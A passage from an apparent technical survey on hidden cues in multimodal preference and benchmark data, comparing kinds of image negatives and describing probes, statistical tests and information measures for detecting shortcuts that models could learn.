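The easiest negatives to make are damaged copies of the original photograph. Wang and colleagues describe their best setting as "cropping 0-20% of the chosen images", which could mean that the crop keeps up to a fifth of the picture or removes up to a fifth. A crop that keeps a fifth lacks most of the scene, and its details look coarse when enlarged to the encoder's input size. An image-only model could use either sign to recognise the rejected image. A crop that removes a fifth leaves much fainter traces, but it may still show everything the response mentions, in which case the "rejected" label is wrong.

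Fu, Huangfu and colleagues (2025), in *CHiP*, add noise instead. They borrow the procedure from diffusion models, which are image generators that learn to turn noise back into pictures. After $t$ small steps, the photograph $m$ has become

$$m_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, m + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise with variance 1, drawn separately for every pixel, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as $t$ grows. Fu and colleagues use 500 steps. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph mostly have similar values, but the noise at neighbouring pixels is unrelated, so it adds $2(1-\bar\alpha_t)$ to the variance of the difference between them. A program that measures only this variance can pick out the noisy picture without identifying a single object.

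Blurring has the opposite effect, since it averages neighbouring pixels and makes their differences too small. Pixelation produces square blocks of uniform colour. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses both, along with edits that change what the picture shows. In its method, Image-DPO, a vision-language model takes a photograph and writes instructions for an image generator or an editing program. The same model then writes a question and answer about the new picture, and a program corrupts that picture to make the negative. Both images in the pair come from a generator, so signs of generation don't reveal which one is the negative, but blur and pixelation do. An edited negative has also been through one more editing program than its positive.

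Pesaran zadeh, Oh and Kim (2025), in *LPOI*, hide a particular object. An object detector looks for the things that the chosen response mentions, starting with its first sentence, and a program covers the selected object's bounding box in steps. With a list of five images, the covered share is 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%. A red circle marks the covered area. A separate vision-language model then checks that the fully masked picture really does lead to a hallucination, and if it does not, the program tries another object. Training ranks the $L$ images from least to most covered with the loss

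$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{list}} = -\log \prod_{k=1}^{L} \frac{e^{S_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{L} e^{S_j}}, \qquad S_k = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m_k, x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid m_k, x)}.$$

Before training, every $S_k$ is zero, so the loss for five images is $\log 120$, about 4.79. If $S_k$ then falls by 1 for each additional quarter of the box that is covered, the loss drops to 1.61. A model can produce this ranking from the size of the blank patch alone, regardless of the object underneath.

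The circle makes the patch even easier to find, but adding it raised one model's MMHalBench score from 2.74 to 2.91 out of 6. Pesaran zadeh and colleagues think the circle directs the model's attention to the missing object, and their maps show the marked area becoming more influential. However, the maps come from a separate image classifier, so they don't show what the trained model was using.

### Photographs from a collection

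A developer can also pair the text with a different, unedited photograph. If the developer picks it at random from the training set, an image-only model cannot identify it as the rejected image, because the same photograph is the correct one in its own example. However, a model that also uses the text can detect the mismatch very easily, as CLIP can for most of the random pairings in a batch.

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Joint Multimodal Preference Optimization for Fine-Grained Visual-Textual Alignment*, look for harder cases among about 17 million images from five collections. They keep pairs whose cosine similarity is above 0.95 with the CLIP encoder but below 0.6 with DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions. The search produced roughly 5,000 pairs. In one, a butterfly on orange flowers faces right in one photograph and left in the other. GPT-4o identifies the main difference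 between the paired images and writes a response for each.

These negatives have no crop marks, added noise or generator traces. Pictures from different collections might still differ in size, subject or compression, so it would be a mistake to take all the positives from one collection and all the negatives from another. Kim and Yoon use the 0.95 threshold to choose pairs that CLIP can barely distinguish. This makes an image-only shortcut difficult, but because they train LLaVA-1.5, which uses a CLIP image encoder, it also leaves the model little evidence for the comparison it is supposed to learn.

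### How the kinds of negative compare in training

Four groups trained a model with several kinds of image negative while keeping the rest of the method fixed. Wang et al. and Fu et al. report results on Object HalBench, which counts responses that mention objects absent from the picture. Kim and Yoon report MMHalBench scores. *MCM-DPO* (2025) is about alt text, the short descriptions that web pages provide for people who cannot see an image. It reports CIDEr, which measures overlap with reference descriptions.

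| Image negative | Wang and colleagues: hallucinating responses (%), lower is better | Fu and colleagues: hallucinating responses (%), lower is better | Kim and Yoon: MMHalBench score, higher is better | *MCM-DPO*: CIDEr, higher is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise | – | 4.9 | 2.39 | 208.0 |
| Crop | 27.0 | 5.8 | 2.42 | 205.2 |
| Rotation | – | 7.8 | – | 191.4 |
| All-black image | – | 9.4 | 2.39 | 200.4 |
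| Random photograph | 40.7 | 10.9 | 2.35 | 194.7 |
| Similar photograph | – | – | 2.44 | – |
| No image negatives | 40.3 | 9.2 | 2.42 | – |

In the two columns on the left, crops and noise reduced hallucination a great deal, while random photographs and black images did not reduce it at all. In Kim and Yoon's experiment, the choice of rejected image hardly mattered. Scores on their 96-image test differed by at most 0.09 points on a six-point scale, and ordinary DPO on the same data did about as well as the best image negative.

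Fu et al. and *MCM-DPO* both conclude that a negative works better when it resembles the original. Rotation is an exception, and Fu et al. suggest this is because it changes too much of the encoder's output. The best amount of noise was 500 steps for Fu et al. and 700 for *MCM-DPO*. With fewer steps the negative may still fit the text, and Fu et al. argue that many more make it so easy to distinguish from the original that the model learns little about the image.

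These results do not support a simple rule that recognisable negatives are bad. Noise gave the best result in two of the three experiments that included it, even though it is trivial to detect from the image alone. Random photographs, which cannot be detected that way, came last in three of the four experiments. When Wang and colleagues call random images "too easy to identify", they must mean easy to identify by comparing them with the text. The experiments therefore vary both how easily a negative can be recognised by itself and how carefully it must be compared with the text, without separating the two. They also measure only the finished model's performance, so they do not show whether the model learned to spot noise.

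### Generated and edited pictures

Generated negatives can show a complete, sharp scene that contradicts the text in one detail. In *BiVLC*, Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark by adding such images to SugarCrepe. SDXL-DPO, a text-to-image model tuned to human preferences, generated four images from each of SugarCrepe's false captions. Annotators picked the best image or rejected all four, and a second round removed examples in which the new image also fitted the true caption. The two rounds discarded 61% of the examples and left 2,933, each with two images and two captions.

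Miranda and colleagues used the same generator for TROHN-Img, a training set of 296,070 examples. Nobody checked the images by hand, and the researchers estimate that about 61% of the examples are faulty or ambiguous. *CF-VLM* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) also uses SDXL, the base model for SDXL-DPO, to generate its negatives.

A picture generated entirely from a caption also differs from the photograph in style and framing, and either difference can reveal the label. Image size can be a cue too. In the sample record that Miranda and colleagues print, the photograph measures 500 by 332 pixels and the generated picture 512 by 512. CLIP's preprocessing scales both to the same height, so the generated picture shrinks more and the two keep different amounts of fine detail. Compression may also differ. Most photographs on the web are JPEG files, and JPEG compression divides a picture into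 small blocks and rounds off the detail in each. A photograph may have been compressed this way several times, and a generated picture only once or not at all.

Inpainting seems safer because the model redraws only a selected region. In *V-DPO*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2024) have a vision-language model list the objects in a photograph with their positions. ChatGPT proposes an unexpected replacement for one of them, and an image model fills in that region. In their main example, the cake that a couple is cutting is replaced with a pile of rocks. They keep an edited picture only if CLIP finds that it matches its own description better than competing ones. They acknowledge that edited and real images can still differ noticeably as a group.

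One reason is that an edit to a single object can change every pixel. Stable Diffusion, the family of models that Xie and colleagues use, does not work on pixels directly. An encoder $E$ compresses the photograph $m$ into a smaller array $z = E(m)$, the model changes this array to $z'$, and a decoder $D$ turns the result back into a picture. At a pixel $p$, the new picture differs from the photograph by

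$$D(z')(p) - m(p) = \big[D(z')(p) - D(z)(p)\big] + \big[D(E(m))(p) - m(p)\big].$$

The first bracket is the effect of the edit and should be close to zero far from the edited area. The second is the error from compressing and rebuilding the photograph. This error occurs throughout the picture, even if the model edits nothing, because compression discards detail that the decoder can only approximate. The same decoder rebuilds every picture, so its errors may share regularities, which researchers call a fingerprint.

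A program can limit the damage by copying the original pixels back everywhere outside the edited region. The region itself still has the decoder's texture and may have a visible seam around it. Saving the result as a JPEG then slightly alters the whole picture again.

### A one-neuron detector on CLIP features

Miranda and colleagues measured how easily CLIP's own features reveal a generated picture. They froze the image encoder of a standard CLIP model and added a single neuron, which computes

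$$p(\text{generated} \mid m) = \sigma\big(w^\top f(m) + b\big),$$

where $f(m)$ is the encoder's feature vector for the image and training adjusts only the weights $w$ and the number $b$. After one pass through the TROHN-Img pictures, the neuron classified the BiVLC images with 100.00% accuracy. A matching detector for machine-written captions reached only 57.00%, where guessing gives 50%.

CLIP's features therefore separate these photographs from these generated pictures without further training of the encoder. Many generative models, including LLaVA-1.5, receive their images through a CLIP encoder. If the features contain the answer in such a simple form, the layers after the encoder can use it.

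The detector was trained and tested on images from the same generator and photo collection, so its perfect score does not mean that it would recognise other generators. This limitation does little to rule out a shortcut, because a model trained on negatives from a single generator only has to recognise that generator. A more serious gap is that the experiment does not identify the cue, which could be style, framing, size, compression or the decoder's fingerprint. The experiment also does not cover inpainted pictures or current image editors, whose traces may be much fainter.

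Miranda and colleagues then asked whether a model could solve their benchmark just by detecting which images and captions were machine-generated. This could work because each photograph belongs with a human-written caption and each generated picture with a machine-written one. The table gives the share of examples in which a system made both choices correctly, except in the last column, which gives the share in which it made all four correctly.

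| System | Caption for each image (%) | Image for each caption (%) | All four choices (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent guesses | 25.0 | 25.0 | 16.7 |
| Detectors on the original CLIP | 66.7 | 19.6 | 19.6 |
| Original CLIP | 75.8 | 52.4 | 49.1 |
| CLIP trained on TROHN-Img | 88.5 | 71.8 | 69.3 |
| Humans | 90.4 | 93.0 | 86.8 |

The image detector never errs, so ranking the two captions correctly is enough to match both images to their captions. A random ranking would be correct half the time, which makes the 66.7% less impressive than it looks. Finding the image for each caption is harder because the text detector has to classify each caption separately, and it will often put both in the same class. CLIP trained on TROHN-Img does far better than the detectors, so it has learned much more than how to tell real examples from artificial ones.

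Still, the experiment shows that symmetric pairs offer incomplete protection. They defeat any rule that scores the caption and the picture separately and adds the results, but a rule that matches the *origin* of the picture with the origin of the caption can get past them. With a better text detector, such a rule could have solved much of BiVLC.

### When generated pictures are always wrong

Every generated picture in TROHN-Img is the right answer for its own caption, a safeguard that most preference data lack. In one-sided training, the artificial picture is always the rejected one. Kim and Yoon argue that a model trained on corrupted negatives may simply learn "to avoid degraded images", and by the same reasoning a model could learn to avoid pictures that look generated.

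The model could reduce the loss for image negatives this way with only a small change to the probability of each token. Suppose it lowers the log-probability of the usual kind of response by $c$ whenever it detects the trace. Each pair then has a loss of $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. With $\beta$ at 0.1, reducing the loss from 0.693 to 0.1 requires a $c$ of about 22.5. Spread over a response of 100 tokens, that makes each token only about 20% less likely. Because probabilities must add up to one, other responses must become more likely, but these can be text that never appears in training.

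One of the losses in *CF-VLM* invites the shortcut more directly. For a photograph $m$ with its caption $t$, and a generated picture $m_c$ with a caption $t_c$ that describes it correctly, Zhang and colleagues minimise

$$\max\big(0,\; S(m_c, t_c) - S(m, t) + \delta\big),$$

where $S$ is the similarity score and $\delta$ a fixed margin. They want to keep the real scene distinct from its alternatives. But both captions are correct, so checking text against image gives no reason to score either pair higher. Giving generated pictures lower scores across the board would satisfy the loss.

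The model averages 89.4% on ARO, compared with 71.2% after ordinary fine-tuning. This result doesn't show whether the model learned to penalise generated images regardless of the text. The task in ARO is to choose the right caption for one real photograph, so such a penalty would not affect either caption's score.

BiVLC is more informative, because a model that rejects generated pictures would choose the photograph for both captions, and so do well on true captions and badly on false ones. The original CLIP does better on the false captions, choosing the generated picture for 82.8% of them and the photograph for 69.2% of the true ones. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) describes this as a bias towards synthetic images, and notes that a picture drawn from a caption tends to show the caption's objects clearly. One-sided training would therefore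 begin by counteracting a preference for generated pictures, and a moderate amount of it might even be useful.

After training on TROHN-Img, the scores are 81.5% on true captions and 90.2% on false ones, which gives no sign of a general bias against generated pictures. GNM, a CLIP model that other researchers trained with edited images as negatives, scores 80.3% on both. A CLIP model fine-tuned only on ordinary COCO captions scores 72.8% and 90.9%, so GNM is better on true captions and worse on false ones. A bias against artificial pictures would cause that shift, but so would removing the original bias, and the two models also differ in other ways.

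The edited picture can also be the chosen one. In Xie and colleagues' cake example, the question is what the couple are cutting and the response is "a pile of rocks", so the original photograph is rejected. A model could lower the loss by favouring pictures that look edited or absurd. Xie and colleagues found that DPO on their image pairs increased the average difference in log-likelihood between the chosen and rejected images by 9.37. The text is the same within each pair, so the increase must come from the images, but a model could produce it by recognising either the rocks or the inpainting.

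If a model will only receive ordinary photographs, a penalty for generated pictures never applies, and the main loss is whatever the model could have learned from harder negatives. The penalty does harm when people ask about screenshots, edited images or generated artwork. Some caution about corrupted pictures is right, because a blurred photograph gives less support to a detailed answer than a sharp one. A black image supports no description at all. Training on it can teach a model to detect whether there is a picture, but not whether the picture shows two flowers or three.

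The claim that one-sided training makes models reject unreal-looking pictures is thus supported by an argument about the loss and evidence that the cue is available. The comparisons of crops, noise and retrieved photographs do not measure this effect. Miranda and colleagues mention synthetic training images as one possible reason their model improved only modestly on Winoground, an older benchmark of 400 examples with two images and two captions each. They say this explanation needs deeper analysis.

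## Testing a dataset with models that see only part of each example

Developers can look for such cues before they train on a dataset. They hide part of every example, train a model to predict the label from the rest, and measure its accuracy on examples it wasn't trained on. Researchers call such a model a probe. Gururangan and colleagues built one by training a classifier on SNLI's hypotheses alone.

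The probe should see only the part that differs within a pair. That is the text when the pair has two responses to one image, and the images when it has two images for one text. Data for models like CLIP can also consist of single image-text combinations labelled as matching or not, and in that case the image or the text alone could reveal the label.

### Running the probes

1. Put the two candidates of each pair in random order and use "first" or "second" as the label. If the chosen item always comes first, a probe can learn its position and nothing else.
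2. Divide the pairs into training, validation and test parts. Keep all pairs that share an image or a source caption in the same part, so that a probe cannot succeed by remembering a particular photograph or sentence.
3. Train a series of probes that receive more and more of each example.
4. Use the validation part to choose the settings and decide when to stop training. Then score each probe once on the test part.
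5. Report accuracy and average loss for the whole test part, and also separately for each generator, type of edit and source collection.

For the second step, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SciFigDetect*, provide a model. They built a benchmark of real and AI-generated scientific figures, and put all figures from the same paper into the same part. For the third step, a series might look like this:

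| What the probe receives | When two texts compete | When two images compete |
|---|---|---|
| Size | number of tokens | width, height, file type, file size |
| Simple counts | logistic regression on word counts | logistic regression on pixel statistics |
| A ready-made score | likelihood under a language model | error when an autoencoder rebuilds the picture |
| One side of the example | language model fine-tuned on the two texts | image encoder fine-tuned on the two images |
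| Everything | vision-language model with the image and both texts | vision-language model with the text and both images |

Comparing the rows helps to identify the cue. If the number of tokens alone gives 65% and a fine-tuned blind model gives 67%, length accounts for most of what the model can learn from the text, and the developer knows what to fix. If the number of tokens gives 52% and the fine-tuned model 85%, the cue is subtler than length, as it was in the three preference datasets that stayed easy for text-only models after length balancing. The bottom row is the reference for the other scores, because even a model that sees the whole example will not reach 100% when some labels are wrong or a matter of taste.

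The results of image probes depend on how the pictures are prepared. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) compares training-free detection scores on 800 photographs and 700 generated pictures. It reports each score's AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen generated picture scores higher than a randomly chosen photograph, which is 0.5 for guessing. One score measures how accurately Stable Diffusion's autoencoder rebuilds a picture. For pictures made by the generator BigGAN, this score had an AUROC of 0.911 when all pictures were resized to 512 pixels, but only 0.528 on crops at the original resolution. For the generator Midjourney, the original resolution worked better, at 0.989 compared with 0.834. Resizing can therefore hide a cue or make it easier to detect. To learn what a particular model could exploit, a developer should prepare the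 pictures as that model does and, where possible, use the same image encoder.

File format is a common cue. In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) found that detectors trained on GenImage, a large collection of real and generated pictures, relied on JPEG compression and image size. Removing these differences between the real and generated pictures raised two detectors' performance on unfamiliar generators by more than 11 percentage points. Zhou and Wang also used GenImage pictures. They note that its photographs came from JPEG files and its generated pictures from PNG files, and they re-saved everything as JPEG at one quality setting. Hu and colleagues converted all their figures to PNG and resized each generated figure to match the real one.

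A developer checking training data should run the image probe on both the original files and the equalised ones. The original files show what the model could exploit, and the equalised files show how much of that is due to format. The probe needs to be retrained on the equalised files. The best detector that Hu and colleagues trained on both of their generators averaged 95.6% on clean figures but 71.6% after light JPEG compression. It had trained only on uncompressed figures, so the drop shows that compression disturbed the cue it had learned, but a detector trained on compressed figures might have found another.

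### Accuracy and its standard error

A two-sample test is a statistical test of whether two collections of data come from the same distribution. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe one that works with any classifier. They label the items of one collection 0 and those of the other 1, shuffle them, and set some aside. Then they train the classifier on the rest and compute its accuracy $\hat t$ on the items they set aside. If the two distributions are the same, no classifier can beat guessing except by luck, and for a large number $n$ of test items the accuracy approximately follows

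$$\hat t \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(\tfrac12,\; \tfrac{1}{4n}\right),$$

a normal distribution with mean ½ and standard error $1/(2\sqrt n)$.

With preference pairs, $n$ should be the number of pairs, because the two candidates in a pair share an image or a prompt and so are not independent. The test then checks whether swapping the chosen and rejected candidates would change what the probe receives.

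Suppose a blind probe is right on 58% of 2,000 held-out pairs. Under pure guessing the standard error would be $1/(2\sqrt{2000})$, or 1.12 percentage points, so the result is about 7 standard errors above chance. Luck is not a serious explanation. To estimate the probe's true accuracy, one uses the standard error at the observed value:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.58 \times 0.42}{2000}} \approx 0.011.$$

Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a 95% interval of roughly 56% to 60%.

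A small test set can easily miss a weak cue. Lopez-Paz and Oquab give an approximate formula for the test's power, which is the probability that it detects a real difference:

$$\text{power} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\epsilon\sqrt{n} - \tfrac12\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\tfrac14 - \epsilon^2}}\right).$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $\epsilon$ is the amount by which the probe's true accuracy exceeds ½, and $\alpha$ is the accepted false-alarm rate. For a true accuracy of 52% and an $\alpha$ of 5%, the power is about 20% with 400 pairs, 56% with 2,000 and 99% with 10,000. But more test pairs leave fewer for training. Lopez-Paz and Oquab point out that classifiers flexible enough to find complicated patterns need more training data than simple ones.

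Very large test sets have the opposite problem, because even a tiny effect can be statistically significant. The size of the effect therefore matters more than its significance. With a million pairs, an accuracy of 50.2% is four standard errors above chance, but a cue that weak would give a model very little to exploit.

All these formulas assume that the test pairs are independent. If the 2,000 pairs come from 500 photographs with four pairs each, the probe's successes may cluster by photograph. In the extreme case, the probe gets all four pairs of a photograph right or all four wrong, which leaves only 500 independent results. The standard error then doubles to 2.2 points, and the 58% is 3.6 standard errors above chance. A developer can allow for clustering by repeatedly drawing photographs at random with replacement, keeping all the pairs of each one, and recomputing the accuracy each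 time. The spread of these accuracies is a better estimate of the standard error.

Accuracy also discards the classifier's confidence, so a correct guess at 51% counts as much as one at 99%. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) uses the classifier's probabilities instead, which makes the test approximate the classical likelihood-ratio test.

### Usable information in bits

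Probabilities also make it possible to measure how much a probe learns from its input. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, build on an earlier theory by Xu and colleagues that takes into account what a model is able to extract. An encrypted text contains as much information about its topic as the original, in the sense of classical information theory, but a language model cannot use it. For a family of models $\mathcal V$, an input $X$ and a label $Y$, they define

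$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](Y)\big], \qquad H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\big],$$

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X).$$

Here $f[X](Y)$ is the probability that the model $f$ assigns to the correct label, and $\varnothing$ is an empty input. The infimum, $\inf$, is the lowest average loss that any model in the family can achieve. The family might be all the models that fine-tuning a certain language model could produce. The usable information $I_{\mathcal V}$, measured in bits, is how much the input reduces this loss.

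Researchers fine-tune one model with the input and another with a blank in its place, then compare their average losses on held-out examples. For shuffled pairs, they need only the model with the input, because the correct answer is "first" half the time, so the loss without any input is exactly 1 bit.

The next step is to find out how much the image adds for a model that already has the text. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extended the definition to such cases. With $T$ for the text and $M$ for the image, their formula becomes

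$$I_{\mathcal V}(M \to Y \mid T) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid T) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid T, M).$$

Suppose the blind model has an average loss of 0.90 bits on held-out pairs and the full model has 0.55. The label carries 1 bit of information, so a model can extract 0.10 bits from the text alone, and the image adds 0.35. The remaining 0.55 bits may reflect wrong labels, very hard pairs or the model's limits. A well-calibrated model that was equally confident about every pair would be right about 68% of the time at a loss of 0.90 bits and about 87% at 0.55.

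Comparing an image-only model with the blind one would not measure what the image adds to the caption. In the table of sofa photographs and captions, the caption alone gives 0 bits about whether the two match, and so does the photograph alone, but together they give the full bit. Hewitt and colleagues developed their method for a related problem with language models. A model's internal features may contain exactly the grammatical information that a word by itself does not determine. Such features look less informative than the word when tested separately, even though they add information the word lacks.

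Measuring in bits also distinguishes between cues that produce the same accuracy. A probe might reach 58% because a faint cue in every pair makes it 58% sure each time, which amounts to about 0.02 bits per pair. Or it might classify 16% of the pairs with certainty and guess on the rest, which also gives 58% but amounts to 0.16 bits per pair. In the second case, the dataset contains a group of badly flawed pairs that the developer can inspect.

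To find such pairs, Ethayarajh and colleagues calculate the information for each example. For a shuffled pair it is $1 + \log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability that the probe gives to the correct answer. If $p$ is 0.95, the pair scores 0.93 bits, close to the maximum of 1. If $p$ is 0.20, the score is −1.32, which means that the cue suggested the wrong answer or the label is wrong. Several of the lowest-scoring examples in SNLI had wrong labels. Developers can read the highest-scoring pairs to find the cue and use the same scores to decide which pairs to remove.

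By this measure, SNLI is badly affected. BERT could use an average of about 1.19 bits from the premise and hypothesis together, out of a possible 1.58 for three equally common labels. It could use about 0.57 bits from the hypothesis alone and almost none from the premise alone.

The estimates can be too low for two reasons. First, they depend on average loss, which is very sensitive to overconfidence. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four models on SNLI for ten epochs, the measured information was lowest after the last epoch, although accuracy had hardly declined. Training should therefore stop when the loss on the validation set stops falling. Second, there may be too little training data, which can be checked by repeating the measurement with smaller portions of the data. On SNLI, 80% of the training examples gave the same estimate as all of them. If the estimate is still rising when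 the last examples are added, a larger dataset would probably reveal more.

### When a probe finds nothing

A probe that beats chance on properly separated test pairs proves that there is a cue. A probe that scores at chance may have missed one, so a chance score from a weak probe is only weak evidence that no cue exists.

SugarCrepe's makers filtered it until a grammar model and a plausibility model performed at about chance. Udandarao and colleagues ran the grammar model again, and it averaged 52.7% over the seven subsets. Two other text-only models from the same family, which had not served as filters, reached 67.8% and 68.5%, and a fourth model, flan-t5-xl, reached 79.5%. On captions with an added object, the grammar model scored 46.2% and flan-t5-xl scored 97.2%. The filtering had removed the cues that the grammar model relied on but left many that other models could use.

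The same can happen with images. Besides the reconstruction score, Zhou and Wang tried a simple measure of how far a picture's features lie from those of known photographs. This distance measure had an AUROC of about 0.57, while the reconstruction score, with a better measure of visual similarity, reached 0.825 on the same pictures. Someone who tried only the distance measure could have concluded that these pictures were hard to recognise as generated.

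Another weakness of ready-made scores is that someone has to decide in advance which direction counts as suspicious. Zhou and Wang also tested a score based on the idea that noise changes a generated picture's features more than a photograph's. Its AUROC was 0.931 for BigGAN but 0.408 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, worse than guessing, because noise affected those pictures less than photographs. With much stronger noise, the Stable Diffusion figure fell to 0.149. Pooling all seven generators gave an acceptable 0.692 and hid the reversal, just as the average over SugarCrepe's subsets hid the 16.3%. Fitting the direction on the training pairs solves the problem for a single generator. If several generators have opposite directions, a developer has to fit each one separately or train a probe that can tell them apart.

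### Training on a benchmark's own test set

Preference datasets usually have enough pairs to set some aside for testing, but most multimodal benchmarks consist only of a test set. The usual blind test for a benchmark therefore runs an existing model without the images, which shows what the model can already answer but not what it could learn to answer. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, propose training the probe on the benchmark itself. Their advice is for designers checking a benchmark before release, and nobody should deploy the resulting models.

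They use cross-validation, dividing the questions at random into five parts, fine-tuning the language model Qwen2-7B on the text and answers of four parts, and scoring it on the fifth. They repeat this until each part has been tested, so every question has a score from a model that did not train on it. For multiple-choice questions, the score is the probability the model gives to the correct option. For numerical questions, it depends on how close the model's answer is to the correct one. The procedure took about 36 minutes for 5,130 questions on a single H200 graphics processor. They then compare the results with those of the same model before fine-tuning.

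| Benchmark | Blind model before training | Blind model after training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| VSI-Bench, multiple choice only | 25.5 | 39.1 | +13.6 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU, multiple choice only | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

Before training, the model scored about the same on MMStar as on the multiple-choice questions of VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding, so an ordinary blind test would have shown little difference between them. After training, the scores were almost ten points apart. Most VSI-Bench questions are generated from templates, and their answers follow patterns that a model can learn without the videos. For example, the answer to more than half of the counting questions is "2". CV-Bench also uses templates, and its questions about which of two objects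 is closer have a similar flaw. Books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, while a bookcase is never the closer object in the 42 questions that mention one.

MMMU, whose questions require a great deal of specialist knowledge, shows why it is still useful to measure the score before training. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the images, and fine-tuning added almost nothing, so its success came mostly from what it already knew. In a set of negatives, cues that a model can recognize from prior knowledge and cues it can learn from the labels both do harm, because a model in training can use both.

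These gains depend partly on how one measures them. On MMMU, counting correct answers instead of averaging probabilities turns the loss of 0.7 points into a gain of 5.4. On CV-Bench, the untrained model often began its reply with a word where the program required a letter, and Brown and colleagues gave those replies the credit a random guess would earn. If they had marked those replies wrong, the gain would have been 18.4 points, but part of it would have come just from learning the answer format.

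They also checked the effect of splitting the data at random, which can put questions about the same scene in both the training and test data. When all questions about a scene were kept in one part, the language model's gain on VSI-Bench fell only from 17.9 to 17.0 points. The score of a simpler probe, built on hand-made features such as the average size of each type of object, fell from 43.0% to 38.8%. Such features can also leak the answers if the test questions are included when calculating them. One can detect this leak by shuffling the test answers and recalculating the features, which should not change.

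Cross-validation suits preference data as well when a developer wants a held-out score for every pair and not just for a test sample.

### One recipe's fingerprint or a general cue

A probe that succeeds on held-out pairs may have learned to recognize the output of one generator or generated material in general. Testing it on negatives from a generator absent from its training data helps show which.

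Hu and colleagues trained nine detectors on figures from one image generator and tested them on figures from another, using Google's Nano Banana Pro and OpenAI's GPT-image-1.5. After training on Nano Banana figures, the detectors caught an average of 83.3% of new Nano Banana figures but only 48.7% of GPT figures. After training on GPT figures, they caught 87.5% of GPT figures and 26.1% of Nano Banana figures. Most of what they learned was therefore specific to one generator. Some of it carried over, because they still flagged figures from the unfamiliar generator more often than real figures, which they wrongly flagged about 14% of the time in the first experiment and 6% in the second.

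Thakur, Li and Stamp (2026), in *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift*, report a similar pattern for artwork. They trained five detectors on pictures from two older diffusion models and tested them on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which has a different architecture. The detectors mistook many of the new pictures for human work but rarely mistook human work for generated pictures. Both studies counted a picture as generated only if its score exceeded a fixed threshold. With pairs, the generated picture only has to score higher than its partner, so a detector whose threshold no longer fits may still rank most pairs correctly.

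A dataset can still contain a shortcut when a detector fails on a new generator, because the training negatives still carry the old generator's fingerprint. Adding generators does not remove the shortcut as long as every generated picture is a negative. When Hu and colleagues trained detectors on both generators, the best one averaged 95.6% across real figures and both kinds of generated ones. The test on an unfamiliar generator is more useful for predicting which errors the shortcut will cause. A model that has learned a general cue may treat all generated pictures as negatives, while one that has learned a fingerprint will mostly misclassify pictures from that generator.

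For text, the equivalent test uses a dataset made by another method. The reward model that Li, Wen and colleagues trained on POVID, with images, got every held-out POVID pair right but only 47.8% of the pairs in one of their transfer tests, slightly worse than guessing. This can happen when the new dataset reverses a rule that held in the training data, as RLHF-V does with length.

### Cues that match across image and text

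Even strong probes miss a cue that exists only in the combination of image and text. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, constructed an extreme case from SNLI by adding one of three code words to each premise and one of three others to each hypothesis. Each of the nine combinations stands for one label. With code word A in the premise, for example, B in the hypothesis means that the hypothesis follows, F means that it contradicts the premise, and D means neither. Every code word occurs with all three labels, so none predicts the label by itself. A model that receives both sentences can get every label right by memorising the nine combinations, without understanding either sentence.

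A milder version exists in the real dataset. A BERT classifier labelled 70.1% of SNLI correctly from the hypothesis alone. When Feng and colleagues added the last noun of the premise, accuracy rose to 74.6%. The model with the extra word correctly labelled 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only model got wrong. In one of them, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the extra word is "camera". A camera is no evidence about whether a boy is crying, but the word helps predict the label because children in SNLI's premises often smile at cameras, and workers who had to contradict such a premise wrote that the child was crying.

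Mixing preference datasets could produce the same effect. The chosen response is usually the shorter one in POVID and the longer one in RLHF-V, about 68% of the time in each. In an equal mixture, the longer response is the chosen one about 50% of the time, so a length probe does no better than chance. Neither does an image-only probe, because both responses come with the same image. But if the two datasets use photographs of different sizes, a model could infer the dataset from the image, then pick the shorter response for POVID and the longer one for RLHF-V. It would be right about 68% of the time without checking either response against the picture. A strong blind model might well expose the problem by recognising each dataset's writing style.

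The 0.35 bits in the earlier example measure how much the image helps, but some of that help could come from such matching rather than from the image confirming or contradicting the text. To look for these cues in image-text data, a developer can follow the example of the single added noun and give the blind probe one crude fact about the image, such as its file size, its source collection or the program that generated it, then train the probe again. These facts have almost no bearing on whether a description is true, so if adding one raises the probe's accuracy, the dataset contains a matching cue, and the increase shows how much that fact contributes. No one can try every such fact, and Feng and colleagues likewise point out that each partial-input test checks for a particular flaw.

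## Human spot-checks and controlled comparisons

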